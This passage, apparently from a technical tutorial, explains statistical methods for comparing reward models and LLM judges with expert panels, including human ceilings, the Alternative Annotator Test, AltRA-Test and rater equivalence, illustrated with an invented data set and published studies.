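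Every estimate also needs an interval. For the invented panel, the 95% interval for agreement runs from about 69% to 79%. Putting both ends into the formulas gives a possible ceiling from 69% to 88%. Stronger assumptions give narrower intervals, but those intervals don't account for the chance that the assumptions are wrong. If the experts form blocs, the analyst should resample experts as well as pairs, because a panel with no one from a minority bloc will understate disagreement on every pair on which the blocs disagree.

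In *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019) stress that the ceiling is an uncertain estimate, so a model can score above it on a particular data set by luck. They found that estimates based on splitting the data in half varied most.

### One classifier, near its limit and far from it

Inoshita's emotion-labeling study of August 2026 measured how much the choice of estimator matters. Its main data set, GoEmotions, has about 3.4 annotators per text. The study expresses the ceiling above as an error rate and divides it by a classifier's actual error rate. The result, called reachability, is the share of the classifier's errors that no model could avoid, so a value of 1 means that the classifier has reached the limit.

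The classifier was wrong on 38.8% of the texts when the emotions were grouped into seven classes. Its reachability ranged from 0.38 to 1.03, depending on the estimator.

- Using the observed shares without correction gave about 0.52. Small panels make the best possible score look too high and the unavoidable error too low.
- Empirical Bayes and another Bayesian estimator for small samples gave between 0.90 and 1.03.
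- The lowest figure, 0.38, also came from the observed shares, after a statistical model had removed disagreement that it attributed to careless labeling.

The same classifier could therefore appear to have no room for improvement or to have most of its errors still to fix. Inoshita treats reachability above 1 as a warning that the ceiling estimate is wrong, not as evidence of superhuman performance. Reachability also varies by classifier. With one estimator held fixed, it ranged from 0.73 for a language model given a few examples to 1.01 for the best trained classifier.

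Inoshita claims only that at least about a third of the classifier's errors are unavoidable, since this held under every estimator and setting tried. Even this cautious claim depends on the model for careless labels having removed enough of the carelessness. With so few annotators, the study couldn't fully separate carelessness from the effects of a small sample. A reward-model test with three experts per pair has the same problem, though it is milder with two possible answers than with seven emotions.

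### A speech ceiling measured on the clearest pairs

The ceiling also has to cover the same pairs and use the same reference as the model's score. Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) tested automatic quality scores for synthetic speech in *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*. Listeners heard two clips of the same sentence, and the researchers counted how often each score matched the listeners' preference.

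In the hardest data set, fifteen people voted on each pair of clips from four commercial systems. On pairs with a clear majority, the share of individual listeners who agreed with the majority was 0.764, which the researchers used as the human ceiling. The best single automatic metric scored 0.528. But when they randomly split the fifteen listeners into two halves, the majorities of the two halves agreed on 53% of pairs, barely more than chance. On an older data set with audible defects, the ceiling was 0.887 and the halves agreed 81% of the time.

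The 0.764 ceiling is too high for the automatic scores, for two reasons. Each listener's own vote helped form the majority, which alone would produce an average share of about 0.60 if every pair were evenly divided. The researchers also excluded pairs with narrow votes when measuring the ceiling, but scored the automatic measures on all pairs with a winner.

The half-panels give a better estimate of the limit. If listeners are interchangeable and the halves agree 53% of the time, even a perfect automatic score would match one random listener on at most about 56% of pairs, and the majority of all fifteen on at most about two thirds. The gap between the best automatic score and its limit is therefore at most about 14 points, compared with 24 points under the published ceiling. The researchers' main conclusion still holds, because the automatic scores are close to guessing under either limit.

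The older data set shows a mismatch in the other direction. One automatic score reached 0.909, above the "ceiling" of 0.887. The ceiling described single listeners, while the automatic score was judged against listeners' average ratings, which are less noisy.

### Ratings on a scale

When experts rate each answer on a scale instead of choosing between two, the usual measure is the correlation between the model's scores and the ratings. Noise in the ratings lowers this correlation. Psychologists have long used a correction for attenuation, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between answers. The correlation between two experts' ratings is an estimate of reliability.

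If two experts' ratings correlate at 0.49, no model can be expected to correlate with one expert's ratings at more than √0.49 = 0.70. A model that correlates with one expert's ratings at 0.56 would have a corrected correlation of 0.56/0.70 = 0.80 with the average rating of a very large panel. The correction assumes that the experts' errors are independent of each other and of the model's.

A panel's average rating is more reliable than one expert's rating. One way to estimate its reliability is to split the panel in half, correlate the two halves' average ratings and apply the correction 2r/(1 + r), where r is that correlation. If r is 0.60, the full panel's estimated reliability is 0.75. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues use the same formula for repeated brain scans.

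Proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), a measure from educational testing, asks how much of the variation in the experts' true average rating the model explains. The analyst can't observe that true average but can subtract the noise from what is observed:

PRMSE = 1 − (E − s) / (V − s).

The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) is 1 − (E − s)/(V − s), where E is the model's mean squared error against the panel's average ratings, V is the variance of those averages, and s is the part of V due to having only a few experts. If one expert's error variance is 1.0 and the panel has five experts, s is 0.2. With E = 0.5 and V = 1.0, the PRMSE is 1 − 0.3/0.8 = 0.625, compared with 0.5 without the correction. Unlike a correlation, PRMSE also penalizes a model whose scores are consistently too high or too spread out. It therefore suits a model trained to predict ratings,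 but not a reward model whose scores have no fixed scale.

Lage-Castellanos and colleagues advise against reporting only corrected scores. In their example, a model with an accuracy of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.2 gets the same corrected score, 0.5, as a model with an accuracy of 0.4 and a ceiling of 0.8, though the evidence for the second is far stronger. The observed score and the ceiling should appear side by side.

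### The model's share of the reachable gain

For pairwise accuracy, the corresponding correction measures gains above chance, because a coin toss already scores 50%. The invented model scores 26.7 points above chance against single experts, and the ceiling is 30 points above chance, so the model achieves 26.7/30 = 89% of the reachable gain. Other references give nearly the same result.

| Reference | Model | Ceiling | Share of reachable gain |
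|---|---|---|---|
| One random expert | 76.7% | 80.0% | 89.0% |
| Majority of three | 80.9% | 85.0% | 88.5% |
| Majority of five | 82.5% | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| Majority view (coin toss on split pairs) | 85.0% | 90.0% | 87.5% |

The raw scores differ by more than eight points, but the share of reachable gain in the last column barely changes, which makes it easier to compare tests that used different references. That share is only as accurate as the ceiling used to calculate it. With a panel of five, it would be 98% using the lower ceiling estimate and 77% using the upper one. Scoring against vote shares has a separate limit, the error that a perfect forecast would still have.

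The model lost the remaining 3.3 points against single experts by picking the minority answer on five pairs. Two clear pairs account for 1.8 of the lost matches, and three contested pairs account for the other 1.5. A developer who wants to improve the model should look at the two clear pairs first.

All of these ceilings assume that the model gives the same answer for every expert. A model that also received the judging expert's identity as input could score higher. If the same quarter of the experts disagreed with the majority on all 30 contested pairs, a model given each expert's group could match every expert on those pairs. It would get 30 matches instead of 22.5, which would raise its ceiling to 87.5%.

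If a model is given each expert's identity, its ceiling depends on how consistently each expert repeats their own choices, so self-agreement replaces inter-expert agreement in the formulas. If self-agreement were 87%, the ceiling would lie between 87.0% and 93.0%. If it were 74%, the same as the agreement between experts, knowing the expert's identity would not raise the ceiling.

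## Comparing the model with each expert in turn

Developers who know the ceiling usually also want to know whether the reward model does better or worse than a real expert. For a fair comparison, both must be scored against the same reference, which must exclude the expert's own vote. Leave-one-expert-out does this by setting one expert aside, scoring that expert and the model against the remaining experts, and repeating the process for everyone on the panel.

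In the invented data, an expert scores 77.3% on average against the majority of the other four, which is the lower estimate of the ceiling from the previous section. The model scores 80.9% against the same majorities, with ties counted the same way, so it leads by 3.6 points. The table shows the results when an analyst breaks the rule.

| Reference for the model | Reference for the expert | Model | Expert | Model's lead |
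|---|---|---|---|---|
| One other expert | One other expert | 76.7% | 74.0% | 2.7 |
| Majority of the other four | Majority of the other four | 80.9% | 77.3% | 3.6 |
| Majority of all five | One other expert | 82.5% | 74.0% | 8.5 |
| Majority of all five | Majority of all five, own vote included | 82.5% | 84.6% | −2.1 |

The first two rows are fair comparisons. The model's lead is larger in the second because the majority vote of four experts is less noisy than one expert's judgment. The third row has the mismatch described earlier, which more than doubles the model's lead. In the last row, the expert helps choose the answer key she is scored against. Whenever the panel splits three to two, the other four experts would be tied without any one of the three in the majority. This advantage is enough to make the model look worse than an expert.

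### The Williams index

The simplest summary of a fair comparison is an index that the statistician G. W. Williams proposed in 1976:

index = (model's mean agreement with an expert) / (experts' mean agreement with each other).

The hypothetical model's index is 0.767 / 0.740 = 1.04. A value above 1 means the model agrees with the experts more often than they agree with one another. The index also has a ceiling, here 0.800 / 0.740 = 1.08. With kappa instead of raw agreement, the same data give an index of 1.11 and a ceiling of 1.25, so readers need to know which measure the index uses.

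Because the index averages over the panel, one bad expert can inflate it. Suppose one of the five invented experts starts picking at random. She takes part in four of the ten comparisons between experts, but in only one of the model's five. The experts' mean agreement falls to 64.4% and the model's to 71.4%, so the index rises from 1.04 to 1.11, although the model has not changed. The average also doesn't show which experts the model beats.

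### The Alternative Annotator Test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns leave-one-expert-out into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. The test is meant for language models that label data in place of people, but it works the same way for a reward model, whose label for a pair is the answer it scores higher.

The analyst sets one expert aside and computes two alignment scores for each pair. The model's score is the share of the remaining experts who chose the model's answer, and the expert's score is the share who chose hers. For ratings on a scale, each score is instead the root mean squared difference from the remaining experts' ratings, negated so that higher is better. Whichever of the two has the higher score gets a point, and both get one if the scores are equal.

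Five pairs might go as follows for the first expert, who is set aside. The pairs are chosen to include every kind of outcome.

| Pair | First expert | Other four | Model | Model's score | Expert's score | Model's point | Expert's point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A A A A | A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | B | A A A B | A | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | B | A A B B | A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
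| 4 | A | A A A B | B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | A | A B B B | B | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

The model's advantage probability is its average number of points, 4/5 = 0.8. It estimates how often the model represents the other experts at least as well as this expert does. The expert's advantage probability is 3/5 = 0.6.

The next step brings in an allowance, ε, which Calderon and colleagues justify by cost. A model is so much cheaper than a specialist that a developer might accept one that is slightly worse. The null hypothesis is that the model's advantage probability is no higher than the expert's minus ε. To test it, the analyst takes the expert's point minus the model's point on each pair, which gives 0, −1, 0, 1 and −1 here. With d for the mean of these differences, s for their standard deviation and n for the number of pairs,

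t = (d − ε) / (s / √n).

For the five pairs, d is −0.2 and s is 0.84. With an allowance of 0.2, t is −0.4 / 0.37 = −1.07, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.17. The model does not beat the expert in this test, but a different result was very unlikely with only five pairs. Calderon and colleagues ask for at least 30 pairs per expert and recommend 50 to 100.

The analyst runs the test once for each expert, which gives one p-value per expert. With five experts, there are five opportunities for a false win, and the tests are not independent because each expert is also part of the reference for the others. The analyst therefore uses the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure to limit the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5%. For five experts, the procedure first divides 0.05 by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 2.28, which gives 0.022. The analyst then sorts the p-values and compares the smallest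 with one fifth of 0.022, the next with two fifths, and so on up to the largest, which is compared with the full 0.022. The largest p-value that falls below its limit counts as a win, and so do all the smaller ones.

The winning rate, ω, is the share of experts whom the model beats in this sense. A model passes if ω is at least 0.5. To compare several models, Calderon and colleagues recommend the average advantage probability, ρ, which is the mean of a model's advantage probabilities over all experts. Unlike ω, ρ doesn't depend on ε, and it distinguishes a narrow win from a wide one.

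### The test on the invented data

Of the 100 invented pairs, the model is strictly closer than a given expert to the other four experts on 10.6 on average, and the expert is strictly closer on 7.0. The other 82.4 are ties, mostly because the model and the expert chose the same answer. Ties count for both, so the model's advantage probability is 0.930 and the expert's is 0.894. The difference is 3.6 points, the same as the model's lead when both are scored against the majority of the other four. These two differences are always equal when there are two possible answers, because when the model and the expert disagree, the one that matches the majority is closer to the other four.

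The many ties also affect how to read ρ. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible ρ is 1, but the judge that reaches it copies the panel's own majority vote, even where that vote differs by chance from the majority view of the expert population. On the invented data, a model that always found the population's majority view would get about 0.965, and a coin toss would get 0.65 because it often ties. The invented model's 0.93 should be read against those two numbers, which will be different for another data set.

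### What the allowance decides

The table gives the test result for a typical expert in the invented data at four values of ε, using expected values.

| ε | t | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.86 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | −2.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | −3.25 | 0.0008 |
| 0.20 | −5.64 | below 0.0001 |

We would expect the model to beat every expert at an allowance of 0.1 or more, and none at an allowance of zero. An allowance of 0.05 is borderline after the correction for five tests. The model and the experts are the same in every row.

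Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for trusted experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because experts cost more and are more reliable. This gives reward models the largest allowance in the domains where a developer is most likely to worry about mistakes. An allowance of 0.2 is also very generous for a choice between two answers. In an invented example, an expert scores 77.3% against the majority of the other four, so with enough pairs a model could pass with any score above 57.3%, which is about seven points above chance.

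Whether a model passes can depend heavily on ε. Calderon and colleagues tested four of their models on ten data sets with a range of values. Above 0.3, all four passed on nearly every data set, and below 0.05, all four failed on every data set but one. The researchers say any value can be valid if it is justified, for example by the consequences of a mistake. They also advise small values when the experts agree poorly with each other. To test whether a model outperforms people, they set ε to 0. An analyst who reports a pass should also report ε and, ideally, the smallest value at which the model would still have passed.

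### Ten data sets and a law benchmark

The ten data sets ranged from restaurant reviews to images of skin lesions. Crowdworkers annotated some and experts annotated others. Calderon and colleagues tested six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using the allowances they recommend. On nine data sets, at least one model passed with at least one version of the prompt.

The exception was MT-Bench, which is also the data set closest to a reward-model test. Three experts compared conversations with two chatbots and chose the better one or a tie. Two experts agreed on 66% of the comparisons. GPT-4o matched the majority on 68%, the best result of the six, but it beat none of the three experts, even with an allowance of 0.2. This is weak evidence about GPT-4o because each comparison had only about two experts. Setting one aside usually left a single person as the reference, and a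 noisy reference makes it hard to show whether the model or the excluded expert is closer to it.

The allowance had the opposite effect when experts rated the emotional support in answers to queer teenagers' questions. Two experts agreed with each other on 69% of the ratings. GPT-4o matched the majority on only 63%, although a majority is usually easier to match than a single expert. It still beat three of the four experts, but would have failed with an allowance near zero.

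Averages over a whole data set also hid differences between parts of the task. On the skin lesions, the models passed on questions about color, such as the number of colors in a lesion, but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. A developer can likewise run the test separately for each kind of question, but should then apply the correction to all the p-values together, for example all 15 from five domains with three experts each.

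Mistral-7B, the weakest of the six models, had the highest ρ on SummEval, a set of rated summaries, though its ratings correlated only 0.12 with the experts'. The experts gave 89% of the summaries the top mark for consistency, and Mistral nearly always did too, which produced many ties. The test doesn't correct for chance, so a judge that always gave the top mark would pass. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to pairs with rare labels. For answer pairs, randomizing the order of the answers prevents a model from passing by always choosing the left one, but not by always choosing the longer one.

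Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) also used the Alternative Annotator Test to choose a judge for *LEXAM*, their benchmark built from 340 law exams, in which a language model grades open answers against the professors' own. The test compared the models with legal experts. Among single models, only proprietary ones such as GPT-4o and very large reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 consistently outperformed the human graders. Two open models together also outperformed them when the lower of their two grades counted. The researchers chose to grade with GPT-4o and two open models and take the lowest grade, partly because this limits how much a model's bias toward its own answers can raise their grades.

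If an analyst tries many models and combinations against the same experts and keeps the winner, some of its lead will be luck. Testing the winner once more on fresh answers would remove that luck. Fan and colleagues had also refined the grading prompt with GPT-4o as the grader, which could favor that model over the others.

### A winning rate from a few experts

With three experts, ω can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, and a model needs to beat two of the experts. With two experts, beating one is enough. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three, because with two, the reference is one person rather than a consensus, and one expert's biases have more influence on the result.

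The coarse scale of ω has the advantage of limiting the direct effect of one careless expert. Such an expert moved the Williams index from 1.04 to 1.11. In a panel of five, she can directly add at most one win, or 0.2, to ω, though she also makes the reference for the others noisier. Calderon and colleagues give an example with exam marks in which a model scores 70 and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people.

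A low ω can also result from too little data. Suppose there are three invented experts and 50 pairs, with ε set to 0. To beat all three experts, a model that always found the majority view would need to lead each by between nine and ten points. Its expected lead is only 6.0 points, the difference between the 80.0% ceiling and the 74.0% agreement, so even the best possible model would usually fail. When ω is 1 under such conditions, either the model is far closer to the panel's consensus than the individual experts are, or the result was luck. Because ω rises with the number of pairs for any model within the allowance, winning rates from test sets of different sizes aren't comparable.

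A developer who can pay only one specialist can't leave one expert out and score the model against the rest. For this case, Calderon and colleagues use the specialist's labels as the reference and compare the model with several non-experts to see who matches the specialist more often. This suits a crowd-trained reward model because it shows whether the model predicts the specialist's preferences better than the kind of people who trained it. Weak non-experts make any model look better, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to describe the annotators in detail and publish their labels.

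### Putting the model on the panel

The Alternative Annotator Test requires a record of who cast each vote, and each expert must have judged a fair number of pairs. Many preference data sets do not meet these requirements, because hundreds of people each judge only a few pairs or the published file does not identify them. Of the 20 data sets that Omar and colleagues gathered for AltRA-Test, 11 did not meet the requirements of the older tests.

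AltRA-Test compares panels rather than individual experts. For each pair, the analyst draws three of the available expert votes at random, then makes a second panel by replacing one of the three with the model's choice. The analyst computes Krippendorff's alpha separately for the all-human panels and the mixed panels. If the model judges pairs the way the experts do, the two alphas should be about equal.

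The allowance adapts to the data. For panels of three it is

ε = 0.1 × (1 − alpha of the human panels),

so the mixed panels may have at most 10% more disagreement than the human ones. For larger panels, the analyst multiplies this by 3/k, where k is the panel size, because one replaced vote matters less among many.

The invented experts have an alpha of 0.48. In a mixed panel of three, one of the three comparisons is between two experts and the other two involve the model, whose kappa with an expert is 0.534. The mixed alpha is therefore (0.48 + 2 × 0.534) / 3 = 0.516, which is higher than the human panels' 0.48. The allowance is 0.1 × 0.52 = 0.052, so a model could lower alpha to 0.428 and still qualify. By the same formula, such a model would have a kappa of 0.40 with an expert. It would agree with an expert on about 70% of pairs, four points less than experts agree with one another. Panel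 size does not affect this limit, which is much stricter than an allowance of 0.2 in the older test.

To account for chance, the analyst repeats the whole calculation several hundred times, each time drawing a new sample of pairs with replacement and new votes within each pair. The model passes if the mixed alpha plus the allowance exceeds the human alpha in at least 95% of the repetitions.

Omar and colleagues checked AltRA-Test on simulated annotators, setting how often the people and the model made mistakes. With four possible labels and 200 items, a model that was more accurate than the people passed 98% of the time, and a less accurate one passed about 1% of the time. With 100 items, the better models still passed 88% of the time. When all the tests could be run on the same simulated data, AltRA-Test passed more of the better models than the Alternative Annotator Test did at the same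 rate of wrongly passing worse ones, and the difference was largest with few items. They suspect that the older test wastes information by splitting the data by annotator. They designed both the new test and most of the simulations, so an independent comparison would be useful.

AltRA-Test's advantage also held when only the human annotators shared a bias. In that case, with both tests at their default settings, a less accurate model passed the Alternative Annotator Test 18% of the time and AltRA-Test 2% of the time.

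Answer pairs have only two labels, which was the hardest case in the simulations. The better models passed 82% of the time with 200 items and less often with 100. A normal approximation gives similar results for the invented model, which would pass on about half of samples of 100 pairs and almost nine in ten samples of 200.

The researchers tested 18 language models on real data sets of text, images, audio and video, in 201 combinations of model and data set. The model passed in 71 of them (35%). With the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination, the number rose to 95, though picking the best method on the same items makes passing by chance more likely. Passing depended more on the data set than on the model. Every text model passed on ratings of restaurants, and none passed on the persuasiveness of arguments.

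The model raised the panel's agreement in 49 of the 71 passes and lowered it by an amount within the allowance in 12. In four other cases, the model failed even though agreement had not fallen, because the estimate was too uncertain. One data set, a collection of small photographs, has known right answers. On that data set, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompting method that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

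When experts hardly agree, the adaptive allowance is so large that a model can pass by guessing. In the simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when human alpha was above 0.1, but passed 62% to 92% of the time when alpha was below 0.05. This is another reason for the minimum alpha of 0.2 that Omar and colleagues advise. Most of their preference data sets, which included choices between images, videos and synthetic voices, fell below that level.

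Discarding the experts' identities also has a drawback. The model is compared with a typical member of the pool, so it can pass by agreeing with the largest bloc. On a data set about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the researchers drew panels from all 123 annotators. When they drew panels separately within each of 13 demographic groups, only one model passed in every group. The other three all narrowly failed among Latinx annotators, though some narrow failures are to be expected in 13 tests. If a specialist panel contains known schools of thought, an analyst can test within each school, as long as each pair has at least three votes from that school.

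### Failing for being too good

In 2025, Jiaman He and colleagues proposed the Statistical Turing Test, which also puts the model on the panel but is used to check whether it is indistinguishable from a human member. As Omar and colleagues describe it, the analyst replaces each annotator in turn with the model and compares the average alpha of the mixed panels with that of the human panel. The model passes only if the difference, in either direction, is within a margin. The margin comes from the gap between two separate groups of people who labeled the same items, so the test needs at least four people per item.

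A model fails if it raises agreement by more than the margin. The best possible model for the invented data has a kappa of 0.60 with an expert, which would give mixed panels of three an alpha of 0.56, or 0.08 above the human panels. With a margin of 0.052, as in AltRA-Test, this model would fail, while the actual model's difference of 0.036 would fall inside the margin.

When Omar and colleagues added an upper limit to their own test, the share of better models that passed dropped from 98% to 3%. Equivalence is also harder to prove. With a slightly wider margin, a model exactly as accurate as the people passed only 7% of the time with 100 items and 52% with 300.

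A two-sided equivalence test suits a model meant to reproduce the variety of human opinion, for example to simulate a survey. A one-sided test makes more sense for a reward model that has to pick the better answer, because there is no reason to penalize extra agreement with the experts.

### Can 100 pairs show a lead of a few points?

Each of these comparisons needs a confidence interval, which analysts usually get by resampling the data many times and measuring how much the result varies. They have to resample whole pairs, keeping all five votes and the model's choice together.

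The five experts give 500 comparisons with the model on 100 pairs, but these comparisons aren't independent because the model makes only one choice per pair. If it picks the minority answer on a clear pair, it probably loses to all five experts at once. Treating the comparisons as independent gives the 3.6-point lead a standard error of 1.9 points and a one-sided p-value of 0.03, which looks like a real difference. Resampling by pair gives a standard error of 3.1 points, a p-value of 0.12 and a 95% interval from −2.4 to 9.6 points.

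Resampling the model's score and the experts' score separately overstates the uncertainty in the difference between them. Some samples contain more clear pairs than others, which raises both scores, and subtracting one score from the other within the same sample cancels most of this effect. For the model's 2.7-point lead over single experts, the standard error is 2.3 points when both scores come from the same samples and 3.7 points when they come from separate samples. Even with the smaller standard error, the interval runs from −1.8 to 7.2, which includes zero. If the test set contains several pairs of answers to the same question, the analyst should resample by question, since those pairs are likely to resemble each other.

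So 100 pairs aren't enough to show that the invented model is better than an expert, even though it is in fact closer to the majority view. More experts would help only a little. With an unlimited panel judging the same number of pairs, the standard error of the 2.7-point lead would still be 1.5 points, and the interval would still include zero. Adding pairs would help more. Five experts judging 200 pairs would do about as well as the unlimited panel on 100, and an analyst would need about 560 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the lead.

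## Measuring how many experts the model is worth

Outperforming single experts is enough to justify using the model only if the alternative is a single expert. If a hospital would otherwise ask for a second opinion, or send hard cases to a committee of three, the model has to do as well as the committee, whose combined vote is usually more reliable than any one member's. The test by Calderon and colleagues compares the model with one expert at a time, while Resnick and colleagues compare it with increasingly large panels to find the size at which a panel performs as well as the model.

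### Two panels and a curve

Such a comparison uses two expert panels. The evaluation panel supplies the labels used to score both the model and the benchmark panel it competes against. Members of the benchmark panel judge each pair independently, and a combining rule turns their votes into one choice or one probability. No expert sits on both panels for the same pair.

The power curve gives the expected score of a benchmark panel at each size. The model's rater equivalence is the smallest size at which the curve reaches the model's score. To estimate it from a real set of labels, the analyst takes these steps:

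1. Set one expert aside as the evaluation panel. One is enough, since scoring against single experts and averaging is the method that Resnick and colleagues recommend anyway, and it leaves the most experts for the benchmark panel.
2. Draw some number of the remaining experts, k, and combine their votes on every pair.
3. Score the combined choices against the votes of the expert who was set aside, and score the model's choices against the same votes.
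4. Repeat with other draws and average the scores. With five experts there are 20 ways to set one aside and draw three of the others. Resnick and colleagues use a random 200 when there are more.
5. Do this for every possible k and find where the curve reaches the model's average score.

The table shows the curve for the invented data, with simple majorities and coin tosses to break ties.

| Experts on benchmark panel | Score against one further expert |
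|---|---|
| None (coin toss) | 50.0% |
| 1 or 2 | 74.0% |
| 3 or 4 | 77.3% |
| 5 | 78.4% |
| 7 | 78.9% |
| 15 | 79.7% |
| Unlimited | 80.0% |

The model's score of 76.7% is higher than one expert's but lower than that of three experts voting by majority. A second expert doesn't raise the score, because a coin flip decides whenever the two disagree. Matching the model therefore takes three experts, so its rater equivalence in whole experts is 3. Resnick and colleagues also draw straight lines between the points of the curve, which gives 2.8 here. This corresponds to a panel that has three experts on about 80% of the pairs and two on the rest.

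The model does much better relative to expert panels on contested pairs than on clear ones, which the average does not show. On the 30 contested pairs, the model's expected number of matches is 21.0, slightly more than the 20.9 of a five-expert majority. On the 50 clear pairs it is 45.7, barely more than a single expert's 45.3 and well below the 47.2 of a panel of three. Without its two mistakes on clear pairs, the model would score 78.5%, just above a panel of five.

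Beating most individual raters doesn't show how many raters a model is worth. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, had 36 people rate how well advertisements fit the surrounding text of a chatbot's answer. For 29 of the 36, a judge based on GPT-5 tracked the average rating of the other participants more closely than that person did. But averaging even two people's ratings removes some of their individual noise, so a small panel might still do better than the judge.

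### Combining the votes well

A benchmark panel's score depends on the rule that combines its votes. A poor rule lowers the score at every panel size, so it takes a larger panel to match the model, and the model looks better than it is.

Simple majorities work well for accuracy on pairs in random order, because the next expert is always at least as likely to vote with the majority as against it. If the reward model supplies probabilities and the analyst scores them with cross-entropy, the panel needs a probability too. The share of members who voted for A is a badly overconfident estimate when the panel is small. With one expert, a vote for A becomes a 100% probability that the next expert prefers A, but in the invented data the next expert agrees only 74% of the time. Even if the analyst replaces 100% with 98%, as Resnick and colleagues do, one expert's cross-entropy is 1.03, worse than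 the 0.69 from predicting 50% on every pair.

The Anonymous Bayesian Combiner learns from the other pairs what a set of votes is worth. If three experts vote A, A and B, the combiner works out how often those votes are followed by another A:

P(next vote is A) = (mean chance of A, A, B, A) / (mean chance of A, A, B).

Each mean runs over all pairs except the one being predicted. To make full use of the data, the combiner uses every order in which the experts could have voted. For example, on a pair where four of five experts chose A, three randomly drawn votes come out as A, A, B, in that order, with probability (4 × 3 × 1) / (5 × 4 × 3) = 0.2. In the invented data, the combiner would predict 0.63 after a two-to-one vote and 0.87 after a unanimous vote of three. The combiner is anonymous because it ignores who cast each vote.

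Resnick and colleagues prove that, given enough pairs, no other rule gives a panel a better expected cross-entropy, so no other rule can give the model a lower rater equivalence. The proof covers any score that, like cross-entropy, rewards honest probabilities most, but it does not cover accuracy.

The next table shows the results of applying three methods to the two versions of the invented reward model, which make identical choices but differ in confidence. These results are for the case of unlimited pairs to learn from and as many experts as needed.

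| Combining rule and score | Cautious version | Confident version |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, accuracy | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Anonymous Bayesian Combiner, cross-entropy | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| Raw vote share, cross-entropy | 7.4 | 2.7 |

Using raw vote shares raises each version's value by more than two experts, and the gap between the versions is even larger. It takes about five votes per pair to predict the next vote as well as the cautious version does, while the confident version is less useful than a single vote.

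The choice of rule mattered as much in a simulation with 1,000 items and ten raters in *Survey Equivalence* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same work. One classifier was worth 1.96 raters with the Bayesian combiner and cross-entropy, 4.31 with majority votes and accuracy, and 6.32 with raw vote shares and cross-entropy. A report of rater equivalence therefore needs to state the combining rule and score used.

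### Three published classifiers, measured in raters

Resnick and colleagues recalculated the results of three earlier studies in which many people had labeled each item. The main figures use the Bayesian combiner and cross-entropy.

| What was tested | Raters per item | Rater equivalence | With raw vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of personal attacks, calibrated | 10 to 20 | 7.63 | 16.43 |
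| Same detector, uncalibrated | 10 to 20 | 4.24 | 9.49 |
| Classifier of news credibility | 30 | 0.48 | not given |
| Reddit vote counts on image pairs | about 50 | 2.39 | 11.41 |

The detector came from Jigsaw, a Google unit, which had collected labels on 23,179 Wikipedia comments with the Wikimedia Foundation. Resnick and colleagues used a random 2,000 of these comments. Calibration, which adjusts a classifier's probabilities to match observed frequencies, nearly doubled the detector's value, so an analyst should calibrate a reward model on separate pairs before valuing it this way. The original study had found the detector to be worth between three and five raters, but it scored the detector against a majority of ten raters and included extra comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks.

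The news classifier had respectable scores but was worth less than one crowd worker's label per event. It used the wording of tweets about 1,377 news events to predict how many of 30 crowd workers would call each event "certainly accurate". Its precision and recall were between 50% and 75%, well above a baseline that didn't use the tweets. But 79.7% of all labels were "certainly accurate", and the actual shares for events in the classifier's four output categories were 83.1%, 80.0%, 77.6% and 77.7%. Knowing an event's category therefore barely improves on predicting 79.7% every time. Asking one person about 48% of the events, and predicting 79.7% for the rest, would be as informative.

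Reddit's vote counts are the closest case to a reward model, because the raters chose between two images. The classifier picked whichever image had more net upvotes. Hundreds or thousands of people had seen most of the images on Reddit, yet the counts predicted a new person's choice less well than a poll of three people. Reddit voters are not independent, since early votes affect which posts later visitors see. The classifier also ignored the size of the lead, so a better use of the same counts might be worth more raters.

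### How far a small panel can trace the curve

With five experts and one set aside, the largest benchmark panel has four. The analyst can measure the 77.3% for that panel, but measuring the 78.4% for five experts would require a sixth. If the model had scored 78%, the analyst could conclude only that it is worth at least four experts. With three experts, the largest panel has two, and the analyst would learn only that the invented model is worth at least two. Panels stay small because of cost. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* notes that using several raters per item makes each item much more expensive to label.

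Resnick and colleagues tried to extend the curve by assuming a shape for the distribution of vote shares, fitting it to the labels and simulating larger panels. Even on artificial data with a known shape, the fitted distribution could be far from the true one, and they advise against the method. A model that always found the majority view would have an infinite rater equivalence when measured by accuracy, because no finite panel reaches 80.0%. For a strong model, the share of reachable gain is often easier to interpret.

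The curve also flattens as it rises, so small errors in the score become large errors in the number of experts. A chance increase of 1.8 points in the invented model's score would raise its rater equivalence from 2.8 to 6.2, while a decrease of the same size would lower it only to 2.3. Estimates from few pairs are therefore too high on average. On 100 pairs, the 95% interval for the model's lead over a single expert is −1.8 to 7.2 points, which includes both zero and the 6.0-point lead of an unlimited panel, so we can't tell whether the model is worth less than one expert or more than a panel of any size.

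### Experts who differ, and experts who err together

The method treats experts as interchangeable. If some experts are more skilled than others, a committee that gave the skilled ones more weight would do better than the curve indicates, and the model would be worth fewer experts.

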